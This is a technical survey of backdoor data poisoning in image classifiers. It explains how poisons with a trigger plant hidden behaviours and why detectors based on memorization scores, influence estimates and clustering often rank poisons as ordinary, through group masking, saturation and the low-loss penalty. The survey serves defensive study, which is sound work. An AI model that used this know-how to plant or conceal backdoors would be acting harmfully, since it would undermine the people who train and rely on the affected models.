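# Backdoor poisons that score as ordinary training data

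## Backdoor poisoning and the search for unusual training samples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine learning model learns in training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding samples, called poisons, to the training data, which teach the model to connect the trigger with an answer the attacker has chosen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists such attacks on audio, text and malware detection, but most of the research concerns image classifiers.

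Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give a simple example in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took pictures of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right corner grey, and added these pictures to the training set under the label "bird". The grey pixel is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and the altered pictures are the poisons. The trained network still classified ordinary planes as planes, but it usually classified new pictures of planes with the grey pixel as birds.

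They repeated the experiment with other classes and other marks. In the eight attacks of their main comparison, 250 poisons were enough to make the network classify between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images as the target class. The grey pixel was one of the weaker triggers and needed about 500. Accuracy on unmarked test images stayed above 92%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. The clean network classified at most 8% of the same marked images as the target class, so the mark alone does not explain the errors. None of the marked test images had been in the training set, so the poisoned networks had learned something about the mark that carried over to new images.

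### Who controls what

The attacker here only supplies some of the data, while the defender gathers it and trains the model. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST calls the first backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker is instead an outside firm that a customer hires to train the model. The paper's backdoored road-sign recogniser mistook more than 90% of stop signs with a small yellow square for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained system. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it. A malicious trainer can change the training settings or even write the model's weights by hand, whereas someone who only contributes data has to work through the samples, every one of which the defender can inspect.

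*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) defines the attacker's task formally. The attacker starts from a clean training set S and picks a subset no larger than α|S|, where the budget α is typically around 1%. A trigger function τ then changes each chosen sample's input and, in many attacks, its label. To succeed, the attacker needs a model trained on the altered set to meet two conditions. It must give the attacker's answer on τ(S′), the triggered versions of the inputs S′ that the attacker cares about, and it must perform about as well as a model trained on S when given S′ without the trigger. Because of the second condition, a defender who checks accuracy on clean test data sees nothing wrong.

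Researchers differ in how much information they assume the defender has. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, allow the defender full access to the data and a free choice of model, but no knowledge of the trigger, the target class, the number of poisons or whether any exist. They also provide a small set of images known to be clean, 30 per class by default. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, do not use a clean set.

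### Labels, rates and counts

The planes labeled "bird" are dirty-label poisons. Their labels are wrong, and a person who looked at them would probably notice. Clean-label poisons carry the label a person would give them. For example, the attacker might alter pictures of birds and keep the label "bird". NIST considers clean-label poisoning the more realistic threat, since attackers often can't control the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a malware database, for instance, but antivirus software may assign the label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisons to work.

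The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, uses rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images in CIFAR-10. The share within the target class can differ greatly from the overall rate. If a clean-label attacker alters 250 images of one class in CIFAR-10, that is 0.5% of the training set and 5% of the class. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images but only 500 per class, it is 0.25% of the training set and half of the class. Many detectors examine one class at a time, so the share within the class often matters more for them.

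The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Researchers normally compute it on inputs from other classes. The rate can stay above zero even when a defence works, because clean models also make mistakes. Dey and Islam found that a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer.

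A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisons it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags.

### Why a 1% false positive rate is high

When poisons are rare, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can flag mostly clean images. In a training set of 50,000 images with 50 poisons, a detector that finds every poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean images produces 50 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so roughly ten out of eleven flagged images are clean. If the set contained 5,000 poisons instead, more than nine out of ten flagged images would be poisons.

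Yang and colleagues report a real case with these proportions. They used a clean-label attack called BAAT to poison 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. An existing detector, Confusion Training, found 98% of the poisons with a false positive rate of 1.8%. Their own detector, SCR, found all of them with a false positive rate of 0.11%. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

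| Case | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisons as a share of all flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 poisons, 1% false positive rate | 50 | about 500 | 9% |
| 50 poisons, Confusion Training | 49 | about 900 | 5% |
| 50 poisons, SCR | 50 | about 55 | 48% |
| 5,000 poisons, 1% false positive rate | 5,000 | 450 | 92% |

Deleting every image that Confusion Training flagged removes less than 2% of the data, which is a small loss. But because 95% of the flagged images are clean, the list is much less useful for deciding whether an attack took place at all. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran a clustering detector on CIFAR-10 with no poisons in it. The detector flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in two of five training runs and none in the other three. Tamang has no explanation for the difference.

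Deletion can also discard many clean images. Dey and Islam studied an attack that leaves every image untouched and changes only labels, 1,500 of them in CIFAR-10. To catch at least 90% of the changed labels in one version of the attack, a well-known detector called SPECTRE had to remove 10,000 images, of which 8,555 were clean. A different check met the same target while removing only 69 clean images. SPECTRE's removals were still worthwhile, because the retrained network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the poisoned one (90.9% against 89.5%) and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to about 1%.

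When poisons are rare, a somewhat raised score is not much use for finding them, so it should not be enough to call a poison unusual. If 50 poisons all score higher than 99% of 50,000 clean images, they may still share the top of the ranking with 500 clean ones.

### Why defenders look for outliers

Early defences against poisoning dealt with attackers who wanted to ruin a model's accuracy. One such defence described by NIST adds training samples one at a time and rejects any that make the model less accurate. Backdoor poisons need not reduce accuracy, so defenders had to look for signs of poisoning in the samples themselves. According to NIST, this approach assumes that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones.

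Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, already had methods for this kind of problem. In the classic setup, as Khaddaj and colleagues describe it, a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the remaining ε. The statistician tries to identify the adversary's points or to get a good estimate despite them. A poisoned training set is similar, with a small number of planted samples among many clean ones.

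Tran and colleagues applied this idea to one class at a time. A "bird" class with 5,000 birds and 500 marked planes contains two populations. If their averages are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each population, a standard matrix calculation finds a direction along which the planes stand out. The method's mathematical guarantee requires a larger gap when the poisons are rarer. The method failed on raw pixels because photographs of the same thing vary too much. It worked on representations, the vectors of internal activations that the trained network computes for each image. The researchers attribute this to training, which amplifies whatever signal the mark leaves inside the network because the mark alone is enough to predict the label. In most of their runs, removing the most extreme samples eliminated all or nearly all of the poisons. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisons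 remained, but the retrained network assigned only 2% of marked images to the target class.

Researchers have since tried many other signals. Wu and colleagues list training loss, gradients and the stability of predictions among them. Memorization scores, influence estimates and representation clusters follow most directly from the idea that poisons are outliers. A memorization score is how much more likely a model is to give a sample its label when that sample is in the training set. A plane labeled "bird" should score high, because a model that learned the label from ordinary birds would be unlikely to apply it to a plane. An influence estimate approximates how much one training sample changed a given prediction, and is called self-influence when the prediction is for that same sample. Poisons should rank among the strongest influences on a triggered prediction. Methods based on representation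 clusters rely on latent separability, the assumption that the poisons and the clean samples of a class form separate groups of representations.

In some published attacks, the backdoor works even though the poisons receive much the same scores as clean samples. NIST describes a trade-off between attack success and the detectability of the malicious samples, which these poisons seem to escape, at least for the score in question. The model may have learned the trigger as a general rule, supported by so many poisons that no single one matters much. In that case, a more precise version of any score that judges samples one by one may not help. Alternatively, the poisons may be unusual in a way that the score doesn't measure, and another measurement on the same poisons should find them. Khaddaj and colleagues question the assumption that poisons are unusual and argue that a trigger is just another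 feature of the data.

### Ordinary under which score?

Whether a poison scores as ordinary depends on the score, the model used to compute it, and the dataset. Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on the same attacks. Against the BPP attack on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the detector Confusion Training found none of the poisons, while Beatrix found 98.4%. Another detector, SPECTRE, found 99.8% of the poisons from the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. At the same poison rate, it found 50.8% on Tiny ImageNet and 20.2% on CIFAR-100, even though Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisons.

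Dey and Islam isolated the effect of the model by applying the same check to the same poisons with representations from different models. The check tests whether an image's label agrees with the labels of the images whose representations are most similar. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean sample, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On images of dogs with labels changed mostly to "cat", the check scored 0.546 with representations from the network trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 with representations from DINOv2, a public image encoder never trained on those labels. This attack changes only labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about poisons whose labels are correct.

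A detector's own rules can also make poisons score as ordinary. Tamang poisoned 10% of two datasets with a small white square and applied the same clustering detector to both. It found 99.5% of the poisons in the chest X-rays but none in CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered test images. The detector flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of a class, on the assumption that poisons are a minority. In CIFAR-10, 5,000 poisons were added to a class of 5,000, so they made up half of it. Tamang thinks this is probably why the detector failed, but did not check whether the clusters had separated the poisons correctly. At poison rates of 1% and 5%, the same detector found more than 90% of the poisons.

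## Memorization scores when many samples teach the same rule

A poison can also score as ordinary because other poisons teach the model the same thing. This follows from the definition of the memorization score, which *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced to help explain why neural networks fit even odd and mislabeled training examples.

Suppose that a training method A produces a model h from a training set S, and that sample i in S has the input xᵢ and the label yᵢ. The memorization score of the sample is

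mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without sample i].

Training involves chance, such as the network's random starting weights, so each probability is the share of many training runs in which the model gives the sample its training-set label, whether or not that label is correct. A score near 1 means the model gives the sample this label only if it has trained on that sample. A score near 0 usually means the rest of the data is enough to predict the label. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

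In Feldman's theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. When a training set contains only one example of a rare subpopulation, the model often can't infer its label from the other data and must memorize it to fit it. When there are many examples, the model can infer each one's label from the others. The theory doesn't cover backdoors, but poisons that share a trigger and a label resemble a subpopulation with many members.

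### Estimating the score

Computing the score directly from its definition would mean removing each sample in turn and retraining many times. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate that this would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 samples, even for a standard error of 0.1.

They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so each image was missing from about 30% of the models. They could then use the same set of models for every image, comparing how often those trained with and without it predicted its label. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet, so an estimate of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from zero.

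Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This shortcut failed completely to detect memorized examples, which they take as evidence that most memorization happens before the last layer. Gradient-based estimates of self-influence avoid retraining, but they are less reliable in deep networks.

The ordinary range of scores depends on the dataset. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had estimated memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang looked at the images and found that those with high scores were a mixture of atypical examples and outliers or labeling errors, while those with low scores were much more typical. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the distribution of scores on CIFAR-100 has two peaks instead of one.

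Test accuracy roughly indicates the average score because, as Feldman shows, the expected average equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained a standard network on clean data, its test accuracy was 93.7% on CIFAR-10, 71.0% on CIFAR-100 and 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet. If such a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the average scores should be around 0.06, 0.29 and 0.42. A score of 0.4 would therefore be unusual on CIFAR-10 but typical on Tiny ImageNet.

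Deleting every sample with a high score would also make the model less accurate. On ImageNet, removing the images with scores of at least 0.3 reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

"Memorization" has other meanings too. In research on language models, it often refers to a model's ability to reproduce its training text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses "memorization accuracy" for a model's accuracy on the attacker's own training samples, with and without the trigger. This is close to the first term of the memorization score, without the subtraction, so a backdoored model can have a memorization accuracy of 100% while every poison has a memorization score near zero.

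### Three illustrative cases

This table uses invented numbers to show how the score works. The last column gives the probability that the model assigns the sample its label when all the poisons are missing from the training data. For the lone mislabeled image, only that image is removed.

| Sample | Probability with the sample | Probability without it | Memorization score | Probability without any poisons |
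|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone mislabeled image | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| One of 100 interchangeable dirty-label poisons | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One clean-label poison | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The lone image could be a plane labeled "bird" by accident. Nothing else in the data suggests that it is a bird, so the model labels it "bird" only after training on it.

In the second case, 100 planes carry the same mark and the label "bird". If the defender removes one of them, the other 99 still teach the model that the mark means "bird", and the model applies this rule to the missing plane. Each plane therefore scores 0.03. Removing all of them ends the backdoor, and the probability falls to 0.02. In this effect, called group masking, each member of a group has a low score because the others make up for its absence. The attacker doesn't need to know about memorization scores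 or design the poisons to evade them, because planting enough similar poisons for the backdoor to work can be sufficient.

The clean-label poison has a low score for a different reason. It is a marked picture of a bird with the label "bird", and the model already learns to predict that label from the ordinary birds in the training set. If every poison were removed, the probability would still be 0.95, although the backdoor would be gone. The memorization score measures the model's prediction on the training sample itself, but a clean-label attack does its damage on marked images of other classes. A defender who removed whole groups of samples could find the dirty-label poisons by checking whether the model still predicted their labels, but would have to test marked images of other classes to find the clean-label ones. The score would be higher if the attacker had also distorted the bird,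 as some clean-label attacks do, because a model trained on the clean images would then predict its label less well.

A single dirty-label poison has no group to mask it, so it should score about as high as the lone mislabeled image. If it didn't, group masking could not be the explanation. The exact score depends on how often a clean model makes the same mistake. Given the error rates Dey and Islam measured without poisoning, one triggered dog labeled "cat" should score about 0.94 on average, and one triggered truck labeled "deer" about 0.999.

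Measurements on mislabeled images support this expectation, although they involve no triggers. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the labels in a training set and estimated how much training on each mislabeled sample changed the model's prediction for that sample. It measured the change as a distance between predictions, not as a drop in the label's probability. The values for these samples clustered in a high range in networks with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales internal activations during training, and were more spread out in networks without it. Although a tenth of the data is a large group, the mislabeled samples did not mask one another in the normalized networks, presumably because their wrong labels followed no common rule. The number of poisons therefore matters less than whether they support the same prediction.

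### What a working backdoor implies about the score

For dirty-label attacks, the attack success rate roughly predicts the average memorization score of the poisons. A marked plane that the defender leaves out of training is equivalent to a marked plane in the test set, so the probability that the model classifies it as a bird is about equal to the attack success rate. If the model fits all its poisons, their average score is about 1 minus that rate.

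For the eight attacks in Tran and colleagues' main comparison, the implied average scores range from 0.26 for the weakest attack to 0.002 for the strongest. By this reasoning, the more reliably a dirty-label backdoor works, the more ordinary its poisons should look. The calculation assumes that the poisons resemble the triggered test images and that adding or removing one poison makes little difference. It doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, because their poisons come from the target class while the test images come from other classes.

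Training on random subsets does not remove the masking. Suppose there are only ten poisons and each model trains on 70% of the data. When one poison is missing, the chance that the other nine are missing too is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Even with 4,000 models, every model would probably train on at least one poison. On average, about six of the other nine remain. The estimate can still be higher than the exact score if six poisons teach the rule less reliably than nine.

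No published study seems to report memorization scores, computed by removal and retraining, for clean-label poisons or for adaptive poisons, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence. The closest work is probably *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025), which studies data sellers who alter images to make them look more valuable. These attacks raise the scores instead of keeping them ordinary, and they do not plant backdoors.

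The low scores in the second and third cases are therefore predictions from the definition, but they would be feasible to check. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of several attacks, four of them clean-label. The estimator needs runs of this kind, but the researchers used theirs to measure the effect of poisons as a group.

### Output as a function of the number of poisons

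Khaddaj and colleagues describe the group effect with a function g(k), the model's average output on poisons it has not trained on when its training data contains exactly k other poisons. The difference g(k + 1) − g(k) is the effect of adding one more poison.

If the output is the probability of the sample's label, the second term of the memorization score is on average g(p − 1), where p is the number of poisons in the full training set. In the illustrative dirty-label case, g(0) is 0.02 and g(99) is 0.97. The 99 poisons together raise the probability by 0.95, an average of less than 0.01 each.

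An effective backdoor requires g(p) to be much larger than g(0), so the curve has to rise somewhere between 0 and p. But it may level off, or saturate, before it reaches p, and then adding or removing one poison barely changes g.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured the output as a margin, which is the model's raw score for the sample's label minus its highest raw score for any other label. The margin is positive when the model predicts the sample's label, and it can keep growing even when the label's probability is already close to 1.

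The first experiment added a small red square to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and gave those images a single target label. Each of 100,000 models trained on a random half of the data, which included about 250 of the 500 poisons, with the exact number varying slightly by chance. The margin on left-out poisons increased steadily with the number of poisons in training, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

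In one of their dirty-label attacks, however, with 5% of the images poisoned, the margin on left-out poisons did not change with the number of poisons in the half-size training sets. The poisons still had an effect, since the attack succeeded on 96.4% of triggered test images when the model trained on all the data. A random half of the data contains about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisons, and almost always between 1,175 and 1,325. The half-size training sets therefore covered only a narrow range of the curve, where it was already flat.

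The flat curve made the poisons hard to separate from the clean data. The researchers estimated the average effect of a poison on the model's output for each training image, then subtracted the average effect of a clean sample. Poisons should get higher values because they support one another, but these values separated poisons from clean images with an AUROC of only 60.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

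Khaddaj and colleagues then trained the models on random subsets with 30% of the data, which contain about 750 poisons. The curve was now rising, and the AUROC increased to 99.3. The poisons had not changed, so they had scored as ordinary in the first test because it measured them at a point where the backdoor had saturated. The result does not show that a defender could have found them this easily, because the calculation used the true list of poisons. The researchers needed that list to check an assumption behind their detector, which searches for the feature with the strongest effect on the model.

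They associate the failure with the very large number of poisons, but the number can't fully explain it. Another dirty-label attack that also poisoned 5% of the images had an AUROC of 97.7 on half-size subsets. The trigger probably also affects how quickly a backdoor saturates. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the number of poisons can't tell in advance which subset size will work, and may have to try several.

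The AUROC for the four clean-label attacks was between 97.0 and 99.9, even though clean-label poisons should have low memorization scores. This may be because the scores use margins. Clean birds are enough for the model to label a marked bird correctly, so the probability has little room to rise, but the mark can still increase the margin. One of the four results is less informative because, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and all the poisons in one class, the 5,000 poisons would make up the entire class. A method that only recognised the class would then separate them perfectly.

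### Learning speed and forgetting

Retraining thousands of models is impractical for most defenders, so researchers also use signals from a single training run. One is how early and consistently the model predicts a sample's label. As Do and colleagues explain, a model should learn an example quickly if it agrees with many others, because they all push the model's weights in the same direction. By this logic, poisons that teach a common rule should be easy to learn.

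There is some evidence that learning speed is a good substitute for the memorization score on ordinary data. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in their survey of memorization research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, that a simple record of when a model classifies a sample correctly during training has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the consistency score. This score is the probability that a model gives a sample its label without having trained on it. It is the second term of the memorization score, and Feldman and Zhang note that it typically equals 1 minus their memorization estimate.

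Wu and colleagues compared how quickly the training loss fell for poisons and for clean samples in CIFAR-10. In most cases it fell much faster for the poisons, especially at high poison rates and with strong triggers. The researchers conclude that networks learn the simple connection between trigger and target class before the more complex one between objects and their classes.

The exceptions were some attacks with the small patch from BadNets. The loss on these poisons fell more slowly than the loss on clean samples, although the backdoor eventually had a high success rate. Wu and colleagues think that the patch may be too small to survive the random alterations made to each image during training. If so, their slow learning would make these poisons look like memorized outliers, even though the high success rate implies that the model could predict most of their labels without having trained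 on them.

A defence called ABL looks for poisons among the samples that a model learns fastest. It isolates the samples with the lowest loss early in training and assumes they are mostly poisons. Wu and colleagues tested it on a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, isolating 500 images. All 500 were poisons when 10% of the training set was poisoned, but none were when 5% was. This difference is less surprising given that 10% of CIFAR-10 is the whole target class and 5% is half of it. At the lower rate, hundreds of clean images were evidently easier for the model to learn than the poisons.

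Another measure is based on forgetting events, which occur when the model classifies a training sample correctly after one pass through the data and incorrectly after the next. Feldman and Zhang point out that their memorization score is not directly related to forgetting, so the two measures may identify different samples as unusual.

Wu and colleagues counted forgetting events in the Blended attack, which mixes a faint trigger image into the whole picture. The share of poisons with forgetting events fell as the poison rate and trigger strength increased, but it dropped below the share for clean samples only when both rate and strength were high enough. Somewhere between a weak attack and a strong one, the two shares must be about equal, and the poisons would then look ordinary on average, again without being designed to evade detection.

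In the same runs, the poisons' gradients were larger than those of clean samples and more similar to one another, especially early in training. A gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly alter the loss. The gradients differed at every poison rate and trigger strength the researchers tried, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the poisons' common target class. Poisons with unremarkable forgetting records can therefore still have unusual gradients. The comparison does not show that gradients can be used to detect poisons, because the researchers averaged over all the poisons and needed to know which samples they were.

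### Poisons that contribute more than others

Real poisons are not interchangeable, unlike the 100 in the illustrative case. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, counted forgetting events for individual poisons in CIFAR-10 and found that 66.1% had none, 17.0% had one and 16.9% had two or more.

They then removed poisons and retrained the model to find out which ones mattered. When they removed the poisons with no forgetting events first, the attack success rate barely fell until about 40% of all the poisons were gone. It fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, then rapidly once they started removing poisons with forgetting events. Removing poisons at random weakened the attack from the start. The often-forgotten poisons therefore contributed most to the backdoor.

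The first part of this result is direct evidence of redundancy, since a large group of poisons could be removed with almost no effect. It also shows a limit of g(k), which averages over random selections of poisons. The curve can still be rising when a large minority of the poisons are redundant, because a random selection removes important poisons along with redundant ones.

Redundancy also increased with the number of poisons. When Xia and colleagues added more poisons, the number with no forgetting events grew, but the number with more than one stayed about the same. They suggest that the trigger is so easy to learn that the differences between individual poisons no longer show when there are many examples of it.

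*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same research group, reports similar results for a related network. Averaged over five training runs, about 38% of the poisons had at least one forgetting event, and those with more events again mattered most. It also reports that a poison's contribution depends on the combination of image and trigger, not on the image alone.

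If poisons with more forgetting events also have higher memorization scores, the most important poisons may have raised scores even when the average is close to zero. A detector that found only this minority might weaken the backdoor more than you would expect from its true positive rate. However, neither study computed memorization scores for its poisons. Clean images can also have forgetting events, so a defender would still face many false alarms.

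## Influence estimates and the penalty on well-fitted samples

Unlike a memorization score, an influence estimate requires no retraining and can be computed for any prediction. A defender can therefore estimate which training images led the model to classify a marked image of a plane as a bird. This should help most with clean-label poisons, which make the model misclassify images from other classes.

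Standard influence estimates have often missed poisons that clearly caused a backdoor. One reason is that they rely on gradients, which are usually small for samples the model fits well.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The method starts from a trained model and works out what would happen if one training sample counted slightly less. In a training set of n samples, removing sample z changes the loss on another input z′ by roughly

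(1/n) · ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The rightmost term, ∇L(z), is the training sample's gradient, or its pull on the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimated shift in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(z′) gives the estimated change in the loss on z′. A positive result means that removing z would increase this loss, so z supported the prediction.

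The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of a convex loss function, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of removing samples and retraining. The two matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits and had a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network with only 2,616 weights.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found much less stable results. They trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and changed only the random starting weights. Influence-function scores from two such networks had an average correlation of 0.02. Exact removal and retraining gave a correlation of only 0.04, so the approximation is not the only problem. The networks were at least 95% accurate, and on such an easy task most samples probably matter so little that their ranking is largely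 noise.

Influence functions can work well when only a few samples are responsible for an error. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmissions from the records of about 20,000 patients, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of the four had been readmitted, and the model made many errors on other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

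Influence is harder to estimate for larger groups of samples. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one sample is subject to group masking. Adding up the estimates for a whole group may not help, because removing many samples can change the weights a lot. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the usual approximation can be loose in that case. Their correction brought the estimates closer to the true values for linear models.

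### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, propose a method called TracIn, which follows the training run instead of estimating the effect of a removal. It adds up how much the loss on z′ fell each time training used sample z. For small training steps, this is approximately

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(z) · ∇Lₜ(z′).

The sum covers the steps t that used z, and ηₜ is the size of each step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive, and an update that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′. Calculating this at every step is impractical, so a version called TracInCP compares every training sample with z′ only at a limited number of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

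Pruthi and colleagues note that TracIn has an advantage over influence functions when many samples are near copies of each other, because it does not depend on the effect of removing one of them. In the exact version of TracIn, the credits of all training samples add up to the total fall in the loss on z′, so a hundred interchangeable poisons would share the credit for a backdoor.

TracInCP was also more stable in K and Søgaard's experiment, with a correlation of 0.78 between networks with different starting weights. Some simpler methods were even more stable but were among the worst at finding poisons, so a stable ranking is not necessarily accurate. When K and Søgaard averaged each method over several trained models, TracIn was the best at finding poisons across their two datasets.

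### Influence on a prediction and influence on a sample's own fit

If z and z′ are the same sample, the influence estimate is the sample's self-influence. For TracIn, this is the sum of the sample's squared gradient lengths, weighted by step size. A defender can calculate it from the training data and checkpoints, without a suspicious input.

Self-influence is good at finding ordinary labeling errors. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and found the errors faster by checking emails in order of self-influence than in order of training loss. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. More than 80% of the mislabeled images were in the top fifth of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. But the top fifth contains 10,000 images, and the whole dataset had only 5,000 errors, so at least half of those images were correctly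 labeled.

Pruthi and colleagues expect mislabeled samples to have high self-influence because they are outliers. Mislabeled samples are expected to have high memorization scores for the same reason, and both expectations are less reliable when many poisons teach the model the same rule.

A sample's self-influence, meaning its effect on how well the model fits that sample, can be low even when the sample strongly affects other predictions, and vice versa. A clean-label poison may contribute to a backdoor yet have little effect on its own classification, while an accidentally mislabeled image may affect its own classification but contribute little to a backdoor. A low self-influence score is therefore weak evidence that a sample is not a poison.

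### Why a good fit lowers the estimate

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, identify a weakness that influence functions, TracIn and several related methods share. They call it the low-loss penalty, and it follows from the chain rule of calculus. The gradient of the loss is the product of two factors:

∇L(z) = (change in loss per change in output) × (change in output per change in weights).

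For a two-class model with the usual logistic loss, the size of the first factor is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. At p = 0.5 it is 0.5, and at p = 0.999 it is 0.001. If the second factor is the same, the confidently fitted sample's gradient and its estimated influence on any other prediction are both 500 times smaller. TracIn's self-influence uses the squared gradient, so the sample's contribution at that checkpoint is 250,000 times smaller.

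Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for a model with a single output and common losses such as the logistic and squared error, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor. This usually holds with more classes too. The penalty also applies to the prediction under investigation. At checkpoints where the model classifies z′ confidently, ∇L(z′) is small, so those checkpoints add little to the TracIn total.

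A sample with a small gradient has little pull on the weights at that moment, but it and others like it may still have shaped what the model learned earlier. Poisons in a successful dirty-label attack may have tiny gradients because the model has already learned the backdoor from them.

An influence function's low estimate for a well-fitted poison may be accurate because of group masking, where removing one poison changes little while the others remain. The estimate is still useless for finding the group. Group masking doesn't justify a low TracIn score, because TracIn is meant to credit samples for their effect during training.

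### The test with 150 handwritten zeros

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem on a task they designed to be unrealistically easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, to the 10,000 training images of frogs and airplanes in CIFAR-10, and labeled the zeros "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified digits almost at random, with an error rate of 47.5%, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane. The 150 added images were therefore responsible for the predictions on zeros.

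The researchers trained 30 networks. For each, they chose a new zero and ranked all the training images by their estimated influence on its classification. They scored the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisons, and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.015, the share of poisons in the data. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC falls sharply when a few poisons are mixed with many false alarms.

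None of the four standard estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential images. TracInCP performed best, but still poorly. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although frogs belong to the other class.

The training records support the explanation. The median loss was usually several orders of magnitude smaller on the zeros than on the photographs, and gradient size closely followed loss. Methods that use only the final model did worst, by up to a factor of ten, because by the end of training the model had fitted the zeros almost perfectly. TracIn and TracInCP also use earlier stages of training, when the loss on the zeros was sometimes higher than on the photographs.

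Wu and colleagues' runs with the Blended attack showed that not all poisons have small gradients. In two published attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd found little relation between the size of a sample's gradient and whether it was a poison. In one, a backdoor in a speech recogniser, some clean recordings had larger gradients than any poison. Self-influence under TracIn depends entirely on gradient size, so it could rank poisons above clean samples in one attack and below them in another.

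### Renormalization

To remove this penalty, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its own length, which they call renormalization. This keeps only the gradient's direction, so a well-fitted sample counts as much as a badly fitted one. Applying renormalization to TracInCP gives a score they call GAS, which is essentially the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training sample and the investigated input, averaged over the course of training. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

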